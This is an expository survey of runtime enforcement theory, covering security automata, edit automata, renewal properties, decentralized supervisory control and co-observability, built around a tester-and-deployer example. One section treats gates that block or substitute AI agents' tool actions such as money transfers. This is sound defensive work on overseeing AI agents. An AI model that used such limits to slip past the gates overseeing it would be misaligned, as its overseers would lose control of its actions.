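# Enforcing system-wide properties with local runtime enforcers

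## What does it mean to enforce a system-wide property locally?

Runtime enforcement makes a running system obey a rule by intercepting its steps and intervening when one would break the rule. Firewalls and operating systems work this way, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. In the simplest arrangement, every step passes through one mechanism between a program and the outside world. Many systems have no such point. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) gives multithreaded processors, drone swarms and decentralized finance as examples. These systems have several components, each with its own record of events, and no central point of observation or central authority. A rule can still cover the whole system, so a mechanism attached to one component has to help uphold a rule about events that it can only partly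 observe and influence.

Several fields study this problem and use different names for the enforcer, the mechanism that intervenes. Control theorists call it a supervisor, reinforcement learning researchers call it a shield, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of safety for AI agents that use software tools, calls it a gate.

### Events, traces and projection

An event is one observable step of the system, such as sending a message or opening a file. A trace is a finite or infinite sequence of events. The theory includes infinite traces because many systems, such as servers, should never stop. The global trace is the trace of the whole system. Projection removes from the global trace the events that an enforcer cannot observe, which leaves that enforcer's local trace.

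Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give a small example. A system has two events, a and b, and one observer sees only a. If the global trace is abbab, then

P₁(abbab) = aa.

A second observer that sees only b records bbb. Deleting events also removes their order relative to the events that remain. Ten different global traces, from aabbb to bbbaa, produce this same pair of local traces, so comparing the two records would not show which one took place. The inverse projection of a local trace is the set of all global traces that would have produced it. If some possible traces in that set comply with a rule and others break it, the observer cannot tell from its own record whether the rule still holds.

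Some of the literature instead represents an event as the set of facts that hold at one tick of a clock. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), define an agent's observation this way. An agent that can see the facts p and r but not e observes the global trace {p}{e}{r} as {p}∅{r}. The unseen fact disappears, but its time step remains as a blank. Suppose a healthy system shows p at every step, while a faulty one has a single step at which only the invisible error e holds. Bollig points out that the agent can detect this fault because it sees nothing where it should have seen p. If the projection deleted the whole step, the faulty run would look healthy. Shared time also lets Gallay and Falcone rebuild the global trace by joining the local ones step by step, which is impossible for aa and bbb. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) distinguishes itself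 from earlier work by treating distributed systems that have no common clock.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

A property is the set of traces that comply with some rule. On a single-track railway, for example, two trains must never occupy the same section at once. If they do, nothing that happens afterwards can make the trace compliant again. A finite trace that no continuation can make compliant is called a bad prefix, and a safety property is one where every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally define P as a safety property if, for every infinite trace σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation, remain outside P.

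The same railway may also require that every waiting train eventually gets a green signal. No finite trace can prove that this rule has been violated, because the signal may still change however long a train has waited. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P. "Green within ten minutes", however, is a safety property, because any trace in which a train waits at red for more than ten minutes is a bad prefix. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, makes the same distinction for computer resources, where "no user waits forever" is not a safety property and "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is one. Many rules combine the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

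Other rules compare runs with one another. Suppose the railway promises that the mean delay over all its possible runs is less than a minute. One run with an hour's delay is acceptable if the rest are punctual enough, so nobody can judge that run by itself. (A promise about the mean delay within each run would be an ordinary property.) Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named this larger class. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of the members. Their main examples come from confidentiality. Noninterference requires that commands from high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users observe. A trace is acceptable only if the system also has a trace with the same public events but without those commands.

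Much of the work on monitoring and enforcement uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to state properties precisely. An LTL formula is true or false at a given step of a trace. It is built from plain statements about that step, the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | Read as | True at a step when | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
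| X a | next a | a holds at the following step | |
| G a | always a | a holds now and at every later step | a ∧ X(G a) |
| F a | eventually a | a holds now or at some later step | a ∨ X(F a) |
| a U b | a until b | b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that | b ∨ (a ∧ X(a U b)) |

The equivalences in the last column, known as expansion laws, separate what the current event must satisfy from what later events must satisfy. An enforcer can therefore check a formula one event at a time. For G a, it requires a now and carries G a over to the next step. The until operator combines safety and liveness. The formula a U b requires a at every step until b arrives, which is a safety requirement, and requires b to arrive eventually, which is a liveness requirement.

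### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor observes a trace and gives a verdict but changes nothing. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Their example is ¬p U init, which says that an unwanted event p must not happen before the system has initialized. The verdict is inconclusive until either p happens, which makes it permanently false, or init happens, which makes it permanently true. If the monitor has only a partial view, there is also uncertainty about the part of the past it did not observe. Bollig therefore lets a monitor answer "true" only if the property holds on every execution of the system that fits the observations so far.

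An enforcer intervenes by blocking, delaying or changing events, or by inserting its own, depending on the model. The mechanisms Schneider analyzed can only halt the system, whereas Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can also suppress single events and insert others. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) also allows delays. The terminology is loose, and many papers on enforcement, including that of Ligatti and colleagues, use "monitor" for a mechanism that intervenes.

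A good enforcer is sound, meaning its output never violates the property, and transparent, meaning it leaves every compliant trace unchanged. In a decentralized system, these requirements apply to the enforcers jointly, because the property must hold for the global trace formed by their local outputs.

Soundness alone is not enough, because a sound enforcer can still stop a correct system from working. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a server that should take a request, answer it once and log the exchange before it takes another. One of the paper's enforcers suppresses everything the server sends and closes every input port but one. No server can break the rule under this enforcer, so the enforcer is sound, but a server that already followed the rule now gets stuck before its first request.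 Schneider had earlier made the general point that an enforcer for a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and that the strictest policy permits no execution at all.

Transparency excludes the enforcer that blocks everything, though in its basic form it leaves a gap. A second enforcer from Aceto and colleagues does not touch a well-behaved server. When a server answers the same request twice, however, it suppresses the duplicate and then goes on to suppress all further output, log entries included. That still counts as transparent, because this server did misbehave once. The authors therefore ask for eventual transparency, under which the enforcer must stop interfering as soon as the rest of the server's behaviour complies. Gallay and Falcone build a similar demand into their definition. Write E(i) for what the enforcers have output after input i. If E(i) followed by the next event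 σ is not a bad prefix, then σ has to pass unchanged:

E(i·σ) = E(i)·σ.

Definitions of soundness also differ, especially for liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues require the complete output, which may be infinite, to satisfy the property, whereas Gallay and Falcone require only that the output never be a bad prefix. For safety properties of infinite traces, the two conditions are equivalent. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so an enforcer that does nothing is sound under the weaker condition. Calling an enforcer "sound" for a liveness property therefore means little unless the definition is given.

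### Four assumptions

Whether local enforcers can be both sound and transparent depends mainly on four assumptions about how the system is set up. A guarantee that holds under one set of assumptions can fail under another.

One of them is what each enforcer sees. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives every local monitor a distinct part of the global behaviour, while the definitions of Tripakis and Rudie allow the views to overlap. An enforcer that has a model of the system can also infer events outside its view. In one of Bollig's examples, a visible signal r always occurs two steps after an invisible error and never otherwise, so an observer that sees r can infer the error. In another, the error has no visible effect, so the observer cannot detect it. In an intermediate case, r always follows the error but may take arbitrarily long. The observer will eventually detect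 the error, but this is of little use to an enforcer that has to decide about another event before r occurs.

An enforcer may be able to observe an event without being able to prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish controllable events, which an enforcer can prevent, from events it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. An enforcer can guarantee a rule that bans logins for three time units after a failure, because it can count ticks and block logins. It cannot guarantee a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. That rule is also a safety property, but the event that completes a violation is a tick, which the enforcer cannot prevent even by halting the system. Other models give enforcers much more power. In Gallay and Falcone's model, an enforcer can change any fact about its own component from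 true to false or from false to true. When several enforcers can only block events, they need what control theorists call co-observability, which means that whenever an event must be blocked, some enforcer able to block it can tell this from its own local trace.

In classical decentralized control, enforcers exchange no messages, and each decides from its local trace alone. Gallay and Falcone make more generous assumptions about communication. Every enforcer can reach every other, messages arrive reliably, in order and unaltered, and no enforcer sends false information. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a lossy network or a compromised enforcer.

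Messages take time, so Gallay and Falcone assume that no component emits a new event until the enforcers have dealt with the last one. Without this assumption, a warning can arrive after the event it should have stopped, and the enforcer can then only detect the violation, as a monitor does.

### A tester and a deployer

A small system is enough to put these assumptions to work. A testing agent checks new versions of a program and reports pass or fail. A deploying agent releases versions to users. Enforcer T is attached to the testing agent and sees every pass and every fail, but it cannot prevent either. Enforcer D is attached to the deploying agent. It sees each attempt to deploy, it alone can block one, and it does not see test results. The global rule is "never deploy after a failed test", or in LTL:

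G(fail → G ¬deploy).

The trace *pass, deploy, fail* complies with the rule. The traces *pass, fail, deploy* and *fail, pass, deploy* both violate it, the second because the rule doesn't let a later pass lift the ban. Every violation occurs at a deployment, which makes this a safety property. It has the same form as one of Schneider's example policies, that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. Schneider's enforcer observes both the read and the send, but here the failure appears only in T's local trace and only D can block the deployment. The description specifies what each enforcer can observe and prevent, but not whether T can send D a message or whether a deployment would wait for it.

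## What can a single enforcer that sees everything enforce?

Suppose a single enforcer, E, replaces T and D. It sees every test result and every deployment, and it can block deployments. Local enforcers that divide these powers among themselves can't guarantee any property that E can't, because E could simulate all of them, showing each one the part of the trace it would have seen. The same argument applies to any decentralized arrangement and a single enforcer with its combined powers.

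### Security automata

The simplest enforcer of this kind is Schneider's security automaton. It has states, one or more of them initial, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and event. Since there may be several, the automaton tracks the set of states it could be in. Each event replaces this set with the states that the event can lead to from it. If the set becomes empty, the automaton rejects the trace.

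An automaton for the rule "never deploy after a failed test" needs two states, *clean* and *failed*. It starts in *clean*, where pass and deploy leave the state unchanged and fail moves the automaton to *failed*. In *failed*, pass and fail leave the state unchanged, and deploy has no transition.

E runs this automaton alongside the system and checks each event just before it happens. If the automaton's current state has a transition for the event, E lets the event happen and the automaton takes the transition. Otherwise E halts the system. Suppose the agents attempt *pass, fail, deploy*. The automaton stays in *clean* after *pass* and moves to *failed* after *fail*. That state has no transition for *deploy*, so E halts the system with only *pass, fail* on record, which complies with the rule.

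Security automata are easy to combine. If several run side by side and any one of them can halt the system, together they enforce all their policies. Schneider suggested giving each host in a distributed system its own automaton. These automata do not need to communicate as long as each one's events all occur at its own host. The deployment rule does not divide up this way, because failures occur at one component and deployments at another.

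### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider showed that an enforcer that can only halt the system is limited to safety properties, based on three observations. First, the enforcer observes one execution at a time, so the policy must be a property of single traces, which excludes hyperproperties. Second, the enforcer cannot predict how an execution will continue, so it must prevent any finite trace that violates the policy, even if some continuation would repair the violation, because the system might stop before the repair. Third, the enforcer must intervene after finitely many events, so every violating trace must have a finite prefix that already violates the policy. Together, these conditions mean that every violating trace begins with a bad prefix.

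In Schneider's electronic commerce example, once a customer has paid, a security automaton can block every action by the service provider except delivering the service. But the provider can still stop, so the automaton cannot enforce "every paid-for service is delivered", which is not a safety property.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable, such as deadlines in seconds, because time keeps passing after the enforcer halts the system. Halting does work if the deadline is counted in execution steps, because a halted system takes no more steps.

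Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, add the condition, which they credit to Mahesh Viswanathan, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether any given finite trace complies. The condition matters in their model, where the first event of each trace contains the text of the running program. A detector with unlimited computing power could read that text and immediately reject any program that will never halt, so the rule "the program must eventually halt" meets Schneider's three conditions. No algorithm can do this, because the halting problem is undecidable.

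With the extra condition, the class consists of the policies for which an algorithm, given a program, can discover any violation in finite time. The algorithm may run forever on programs that comply. One such policy is that a program never writes to the boot sector of a disk. No algorithm can predict for every program whether it will comply, but an enforcer can wait until a program attempts the write and then intervene. Hamlen and colleagues also found that the four conditions give only an upper bound on what execution monitors can enforce, since some policies that satisfy all four are still unenforceable by any such monitor.

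In a different model, Ligatti and colleagues showed that an enforcer limited to accepting events or halting the system can soundly and transparently enforce a property if and only if it is a safety property, an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace satisfies it, and the empty trace satisfies it. The last condition excludes the property that no trace satisfies, because an enforcer could not produce any compliant output for it.

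### Dropping and inserting events

Halting is a drastic response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies enforcers that transform a trace. The input is what the system attempts, and the output is what the outside world observes. The paper defines four kinds of automaton.

| Automaton | What it can do with an attempted event | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Let it through or halt the system | No message after a file has been read |
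| Suppression | Also drop the event and continue | Users must use an authenticated login |
| Insertion | Let it through, insert other events first, or halt the system | A cable-car passenger must show a ticket, before or after boarding |
| Edit | All of the above | Taking apples and paying for them must happen together or not at all |

The last three examples rely on a loose form of transparency, which only requires the output to be equivalent to a compliant input. In the login example, an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone, so a suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the output is equivalent to the input, and if none follows, the output contains nothing forbidden. In the cable-car example, showing a ticket twice does no harm, so an insertion automaton can show a ticket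 for any passenger who boards without showing one.

The apple market needs an enforcer that can both suppress and insert actions. When a customer pays, an insertion automaton cannot let the payment through, because the customer may never take the apples. It cannot halt the system either, because the customer may be about to take them. If it inserts the taking itself, the customer may then take the apples too, duplicating the action. An edit automaton holds the payment back until the customer takes the apples, and then outputs both actions.

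Ligatti and colleagues also considered a strict form of transparency called precise enforcement, in which the enforcer must output each event of a compliant trace before it looks at the next one. If the system can attempt any sequence of events, all four automata then enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose a finite trace violates the rule but has a compliant continuation. The enforcer must alter the finite trace in case the system stops there, but if the system continues and completes the compliant trace, the enforcer has already interfered with it. Dropping and inserting events therefore extends the range of enforceable properties here only if the enforcer may also delay or rewrite compliant behaviour.

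Knowledge of the system can make up for some of this. Suppose a program always acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it. A new rule allows only one use before the release. A suppression automaton can let the acquisition through at once, because a release always follows, and drop any second use. A truncation automaton would have to halt the program at the second use, before the release.

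### Buffering and renewal properties

An edit automaton needs only two kinds of step. It can add an event to the output without consuming any input, or consume an input event without outputting it. To let an event through, it outputs a copy and then consumes the original. These steps allow a general strategy of holding events in a buffer until the whole trace so far complies, and then releasing them.

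Consider the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, where one confirmation covers all earlier payments:

G(pay → F confirm).

A finite trace complies if no payment comes after the last confirmation. The table follows an edit automaton as a system attempts six events.

| Step | Attempted event | Buffer afterwards | Total output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search | empty | search |
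| 2 | pay | pay | search |
| 3 | search | pay, search | search |
| 4 | confirm | empty | search, pay, search, confirm |
| 5 | pay | pay | search, pay, search, confirm |
| 6 | search | pay, search | search, pay, search, confirm |

At step 4, the automaton outputs *pay*, *search* and *confirm* one at a time and then consumes the original *confirm*. It holds back the harmless search at step 3 because releasing it before the payment would change the order of a compliant trace. If no further confirmation arrives, the second payment and everything after it stay in the buffer forever.

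*Edit Automata* covers only finite traces, and for those Ligatti and colleagues proved that this strategy can enforce every property that an algorithm can decide and that the empty trace satisfies. Infinite traces are harder, because the buffer may never empty. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti and colleagues therefore introduced renewal properties. A property P is a renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ,

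σ satisfies P if and only if infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P.

Each direction of this definition ensures one of the two requirements on an enforcer. If σ complies, it has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so the enforcer keeps emptying its buffer and eventually outputs every event, which makes it transparent. If σ violates the property, it has only finitely many compliant prefixes, and the output stops at the longest of them, so the enforcer is sound.

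Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant trace comply, and a violating trace has no compliant prefixes after its first noncompliant one. The payment rule is also a renewal property, but it is a liveness property, since a confirmation can repair any finite trace. Some renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, a rule may let users collect credentials and then log in, as often as they like, but never as the root user. A user who collects credentials forever and never logs in violates this rule, but a non-root login could repair any finite prefix of that trace, so the rule is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing can repair a trace that contains a root login.

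Small changes to a rule can take it out of the class. Suppose that every payment needs its own confirmation, and consider the trace

pay₁, pay₂, confirm₁, pay₃, confirm₂, pay₄, confirm₃, …

Every payment here is eventually confirmed, so the infinite trace complies. But from the first event on, at least one payment is always waiting, so the only compliant finite prefix is the empty one. An edit automaton that uses the buffer would output nothing. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about programs that open and close several resources. Termination also falls outside the class. Every finite trace satisfies it, so a run that never ends has infinitely many compliant prefixes even though the run itself violates the property.

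If edit automata must output every compliant input unchanged, they can enforce almost exactly the renewal properties. The one exception arises when a trace has only one compliant continuation left. If the automaton can compute that continuation, it can stop reading input and produce the remaining events itself.

The definition puts no limit on how long events wait or how large the buffer grows. It also assumes that the system can keep running while the enforcer withholds the system's earlier actions. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice. An enforcer cannot withhold an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send the email. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

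### What happens to traces that break the rule

*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) compares two automata. Ligatti and colleagues drew the first by hand for an apple market. It issues a warning when a customer takes apples without paying immediately, then continues. The second is the automaton in the general proof about edit automata. It only delays events, so its output is always the longest compliant prefix of its input. Bielova and Massacci tried as an exercise to derive the market automaton from the general proof, but could not.

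| Attempted events | Output of the hand-drawn automaton | Output of the automaton from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| pay 1, take 1 | take 1, pay 1 | pay 1, take 1 |
| take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, take 2, pay 2 | nothing |
| pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | browse, warn | nothing |

In the second row, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes them. From the English description of the policy, Bielova and Massacci expected a warning followed by *browse, pay 2, take 2*. The automaton from the proof suppresses everything, including the valid purchase, because no later actions can repair the first mistake. The hand-drawn automaton keeps the valid purchase but loses the browsing.

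The theorem still holds, but the objection shows that soundness and transparency constrain the output too little when the input breaks the rule. They determine the output for a compliant input, but for any other input they require only that the output comply, and an empty output does. Bielova and Massacci responded by dividing edit automata into finer classes according to their output, separating those that only delay events from those that can also correct a bad trace. Aceto and colleagues' eventual transparency addresses the same weakness.

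### Events an enforcer can see but not prevent

So far, E has needed to block only deployments. Now reverse the rule, so that no test may fail after a deployment:

G(deploy → G ¬fail).

This is also a safety property, with *deploy, fail* as a bad prefix. But E can observe test failures, not prevent them. The trace *deploy* satisfies the property, so a transparent enforcer has to allow it, and a later test failure would then violate the property. Blocking every deployment would be sound, but it would also block deployments that aren't followed by a failure.

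Basin and colleagues built this restriction into the definition of enforceability. They call a policy enforceable if some algorithm can check each event before it happens and decide whether to accept it. The algorithm must always reach a decision, accept every event that the enforcer can only observe, let through exactly the compliant traces, and accept the empty trace. They consider only traces that can occur, which for a system with a clock means traces in which time never stops.

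This definition requires a stricter notion of safety, in which every violating trace, finite or infinite, has a bad prefix that does not end in an event the enforcer can only observe. The original deployment rule meets this condition because each violation first appears at a deployment. The reversed rule does not, because the trace *deploy, fail* becomes irreparable only at its last event, the failure.

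Because of this distinction, a policy's enforceability also needs to be checked before an enforcer is built. Basin and colleagues proved that this check is PSPACE-complete when a finite automaton describes the policy. The check needs only modest memory relative to the policy's size, but it is as hard as any problem solvable within that memory limit and may take a very long time. For policies described by context-free grammars, which can express unlimited nesting, no algorithm can perform the check in every case. When a policy described by a finite automaton is enforceable, their method also constructs the enforcer.

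### Irreversible actions

Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties because they can buffer actions, but buffering fails when an action takes effect immediately and irreversibly. *What Can Be Enforced?* studies this case for AI agents that send emails, transfer money and call other software tools. Its enforcer, the gate, examines each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. It cannot hold an action back to decide later. A blocked action has no outside effect, and the agent can then propose something else. Transparency is as strict as in precise enforcement. If the proposed actions comply, the gate must let each one through unchanged as it comes.

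By Theorem 1 of the paper, a deterministic gate can soundly and transparently enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and a certain type of automaton can recognize its good prefixes, the finite traces that are not bad prefixes. This automaton has finitely many control states, registers that store data, and counters attached to items such as recipients. If the gate may use any algorithm, the second condition is that some algorithm can recognize the good prefixes. The theorem assumes that the gate's information about each action is correct, and the paper treats fallible judges separately.

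Such a gate can enforce a daily spending cap. It keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the cap. If the cap is $100 and a recipient has already been sent $80 that day, the gate allows another $20 but blocks another $30. This works even if the number of possible amounts and recipients is unlimited, because every violation occurs at one identifiable transfer, which the gate can refuse.

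A gate can enforce only safety properties, and the proof resembles the argument about precise enforcement. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite trace x violates it even though every finite prefix of x has a compliant continuation. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the history followed by the proposed action is also the start of some compliant trace. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action on that trace, and a deterministic gate makes the same decision given the same history, so it allows the action in x too. The gate therefore allows all of x. Random decisions do not help, because the gate would still have to allow each action with probability one.

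This argument is valid if soundness requires the complete output to satisfy the policy. The paper's formal definition is weaker and rules out only bad prefixes. Under that definition, a gate that allowed everything would be sound for any liveness property, and the theorem would be false as stated.

Proposition 1 uses the payment rule to show that edit automata can enforce a rule that gates cannot. Suppose an agent proposes a payment that nobody can reverse once the gate allows it. The gate must allow or block the payment immediately, with the same information whether or not the agent will go on to propose a confirmation. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the output violates the rule. If it blocks the payment and the agent would have confirmed it, the gate has interfered with a compliant trace. Substitution does not help, because a different action would change a compliant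 trace and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible. An edit automaton avoids the choice by keeping the payment in its buffer until the confirmation arrives.

A gate can enforce a stricter safety rule in place of the original one, such as "after a payment, allow nothing except its confirmation". This prevents the agent from moving on to other work while a payment is unconfirmed, but it also blocks compliant traces such as *pay, search, confirm*. The gate still cannot make the agent confirm, so if the agent stops after paying, the payment stays unconfirmed. Schneider's service provider can likewise take a customer's money and do nothing more.

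## When can enforcers that never communicate do as well?

Local enforcers can never guarantee more than a single enforcer with all their observations and powers combined. Control theorists have worked out exactly when local enforcers can guarantee as much without communicating. According to *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems* (Rudie and Willems, 1993), the first solution for rules under which every prefix of a legal trace is legal appeared in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues, 1988). The central condition, co-observability, comes from *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992).

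### The control problem

Control theorists call the system to be controlled a plant. Let L(G) be the set of finite traces that an unrestrained plant G can produce, and let K be the set of legal ones. For now, assume that every prefix of a legal trace is legal, as with a safety property. Each enforcer can observe some events and block some events, and the two sets may differ. An enforcer may even be able to block an event it cannot see, as Huang (2005) points out in *Transition-based coobservability in Distributed Discrete-Event Systems*. When the global trace so far is s, enforcer i uses only its local trace Pᵢ(s) to decide what to block. An event can happen only if no enforcer blocks it. After a block, the plant can do something else. Enforcers can only block events, not delay, change or insert them.

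The task is to find enforcers under which the plant can produce exactly the traces in K. Such enforcers are sound because they exclude every illegal trace, and transparent because they allow every legal one, in the strict sense that they let each legal event through as it occurs.

### Controllability and co-observability

K is controllable if an event that no enforcer can block never turns a legal trace into an illegal one. If Σᵤ is the set of these uncontrollable events, the condition is

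KΣᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K.

The left side contains every trace that the plant can produce by adding one uncontrollable event to a legal trace. "Never deploy after a failed test" is controllable, because adding a pass or a fail to a legal trace never breaks the rule. The reversed rule, that no test may fail after a deployment, is not controllable, so E could not enforce it. Controllability depends only on what the enforcers can control together, so dividing the work among several of them does not affect it.

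Co-observability concerns the events that at least one enforcer can block. Suppose that the trace so far is s and that the next event, σ, would make it illegal. Some enforcer has to block σ. Enforcer i can do so without blocking legal behaviour only if σ would also be illegal after every other legal trace that looks the same to it. K is co-observable if there is always an enforcer in this position. In the notation of Schmidt, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, whenever s is in K and sσ is in L(G) but not in K, some enforcer i that can block σ must satisfy

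Pᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ(s))σ ∩ K = ∅.

In words, adding σ to a trace that looks like s to enforcer i never gives a legal trace.

If only one enforcer can block σ, it must be able to tell from its own observations when σ has to be blocked. If two can, then for each legal trace s after which σ must be blocked, it is enough that one of them can tell. Co-observability fails only when neither can for some s. In that case, enforcer 1 cannot distinguish s from some legal trace s′, enforcer 2 cannot distinguish s from some legal trace s″, and σ is legal after each of s′ and s″. The traces s′ and s″ can be different.

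A single enforcer that sees every event can distinguish s from anything else, so the condition always holds. This is why controllability alone determined what E could enforce by blocking deployments.

### The existence theorem

If K contains at least the empty trace, enforcers that produce exactly K exist if and only if K is controllable and co-observable.

Suppose first that both conditions hold. Let each enforcer block an event σ exactly when σ would be illegal after every legal trace that fits its local trace. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. The empty trace is legal. Suppose the trace so far, s, is legal and the plant can produce σ next.

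- If sσ is legal, then s is itself a trace that fits every enforcer's observations and allows σ. No enforcer blocks σ, so it can happen.
- If sσ is illegal, controllability ensures that at least one enforcer can block σ. By co-observability, one of those enforcers finds σ illegal after every legal trace that fits its observations, so it blocks σ.

The plant therefore produces all the legal traces and nothing else.

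Now suppose that some set of enforcers produces exactly K. If an uncontrollable event can follow a legal trace, the enforcers cannot prevent it, so the resulting trace must be legal. K is therefore controllable. To show that K is also co-observable, take a legal trace s after which an event σ is possible but illegal. Since σ never happens there, some enforcer i blocks it. If σ were legal after another trace s′ that looks the same to enforcer i, that enforcer would also block σ after s′, and the enforcers would not produce all of K. So no such s′ exists, and K is co-observable.

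The first half of the proof does not need co-observability to show that legal events pass, because an enforcer that cannot tell whether an event is legal allows it. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) notes that this permissive policy always preserves the legal traces, and that co-observability is needed only for safety.

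The general theorem has a third condition, for plants in which some traces count as completed tasks. Write Lₘ(G) for the completed traces of the plant, and let K now contain only the completed traces that the designer wants. If K̄ is the set of all prefixes of traces in K, the closure condition is

K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G) = K.

Suppose the plant counts both *pass* and *pass, deploy* as complete, but the designer accepts only *pass, deploy*. The closure condition fails, because the enforcers have to allow *pass* on the way to the deployment and can't force the plant to continue. Closure holds automatically if every trace counts as complete and K contains all its own prefixes. When all three conditions hold, enforcers exist that achieve K and never leave the plant unable to complete a task.

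### The tester and the deployer again

In the deployment example, the plant can produce any sequence of *pass*, *fail* and *deploy*, and K contains the sequences with no deployment after a failure. K is controllable. To test co-observability, let s be *fail* and let σ be *deploy*. Only enforcer D can block the deployment, and D sees neither passes nor failures. If ε is the empty trace,

P_D(fail) = P_D(pass) = ε.

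A deployment after *pass* is legal, so a transparent D has to allow it. D must also allow a deployment after *fail*, because it has the same information in both cases. Co-observability therefore fails, and no other program for D would fix this. D also can't block only the risky deployments. However many deployments it has seen, a test may have failed since the last one, so a sound D has to block every deployment.

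Any one of three changes to the system restores co-observability. The table shows what happens after *fail*, when the next deployment must be blocked.

| Arrangement | Enforcer that can block the deployment | What it has observed | A trace that looks the same but allows deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D | nothing | *pass* |
| D sees failures | D | *fail* | none |
| T can veto deployments | T, as well as D | T has observed *fail* | none for T |
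| T reports failures to D | D | T's report | none |

The check also works for longer traces. Deployment is illegal after a legal trace exactly when that trace contains a failure. When it does, in each of the three repaired arrangements, an enforcer that can block deployments has a failure, or the report of one, in its local trace. Every trace that fits its observations must then contain a failure, so it can safely block the deployment.

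The veto works even though T never observes a deployment. D has no more information than before and allows every deployment, but T's block is enough. Some stricter conditions would rule this out. One is conormality, which Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) discuss in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*. Under conormality, no enforcer may block an event it cannot observe.

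Huang studied the message repair for rules that are not co-observable but that a single enforcer with the combined observations could enforce. An enforcer that sees an event may report it to another. Whether it does can depend on the state of the system, so the same event can be visible to the receiver at some points and invisible at others. Here T needs to send only one message in the whole run, to report the first failure, because nothing that happens later can lift the ban.

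This assumes the message arrives before the next deployment. If the plant can produce *fail, deploy* while the report is in transit, co-observability does not hold, for the original reason. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) considers a stricter condition for networks, under which some enforcer must be able to block with certainty despite the delays. The deployment system can meet this condition if each deployment waits until any earlier report has arrived.

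In larger systems, deciding which observations enforcers should report is a separate problem. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages* gives the example of a blocked tunnel, where enforcers at other crossroads have to close the streets that lead to it although they detect nothing wrong themselves. Sharing every observation would give each enforcer the combined view but require the most messages, so the paper's method looks for a smaller set of events to share. A fast algorithm can find an acceptable set, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

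### What an enforcer has to know

Ricker and Rudie (2000), in *Know Means No*, restated co-observability in terms of knowledge. In their technical sense, an enforcer knows a statement if the statement is true after every trace that fits its observations. Their condition, which combines controllability and co-observability, requires that for every trace and every event σ, at least one of the following holds:

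- σ cannot happen next.
- σ is legal.
- Some enforcer that can block σ knows that σ is not legal.

After a failure in the original deployment system, T has the information that a deployment would be illegal but cannot block it, and D, which can block it, lacks that information. Each repair gives one enforcer both the information and the ability to block the deployment.

No enforcer has to know that an event is legal before allowing it. Ricker and Rudie first tried a stronger condition, that some enforcer must always know whether an event is legal, and found that it excluded problems that enforcers could solve. A small example in *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022), derived from one by Rudie and Wonham, shows why. The version here adds an event c to make the decision concrete. Enforcer 1 sees only a, enforcer 2 sees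 only b, and both can block c. The plant can produce c after the traces a, b, ab and bb, but c is legal only after the trace b.

| Trace so far | Enforcer 1 has seen | Enforcer 2 has seen | Is c legal? | Who knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | nothing | no | both |
| b | nothing | b | yes | neither |
| ab | a | b | no | enforcer 1 |
| bb | nothing | bb | no | enforcer 2 |

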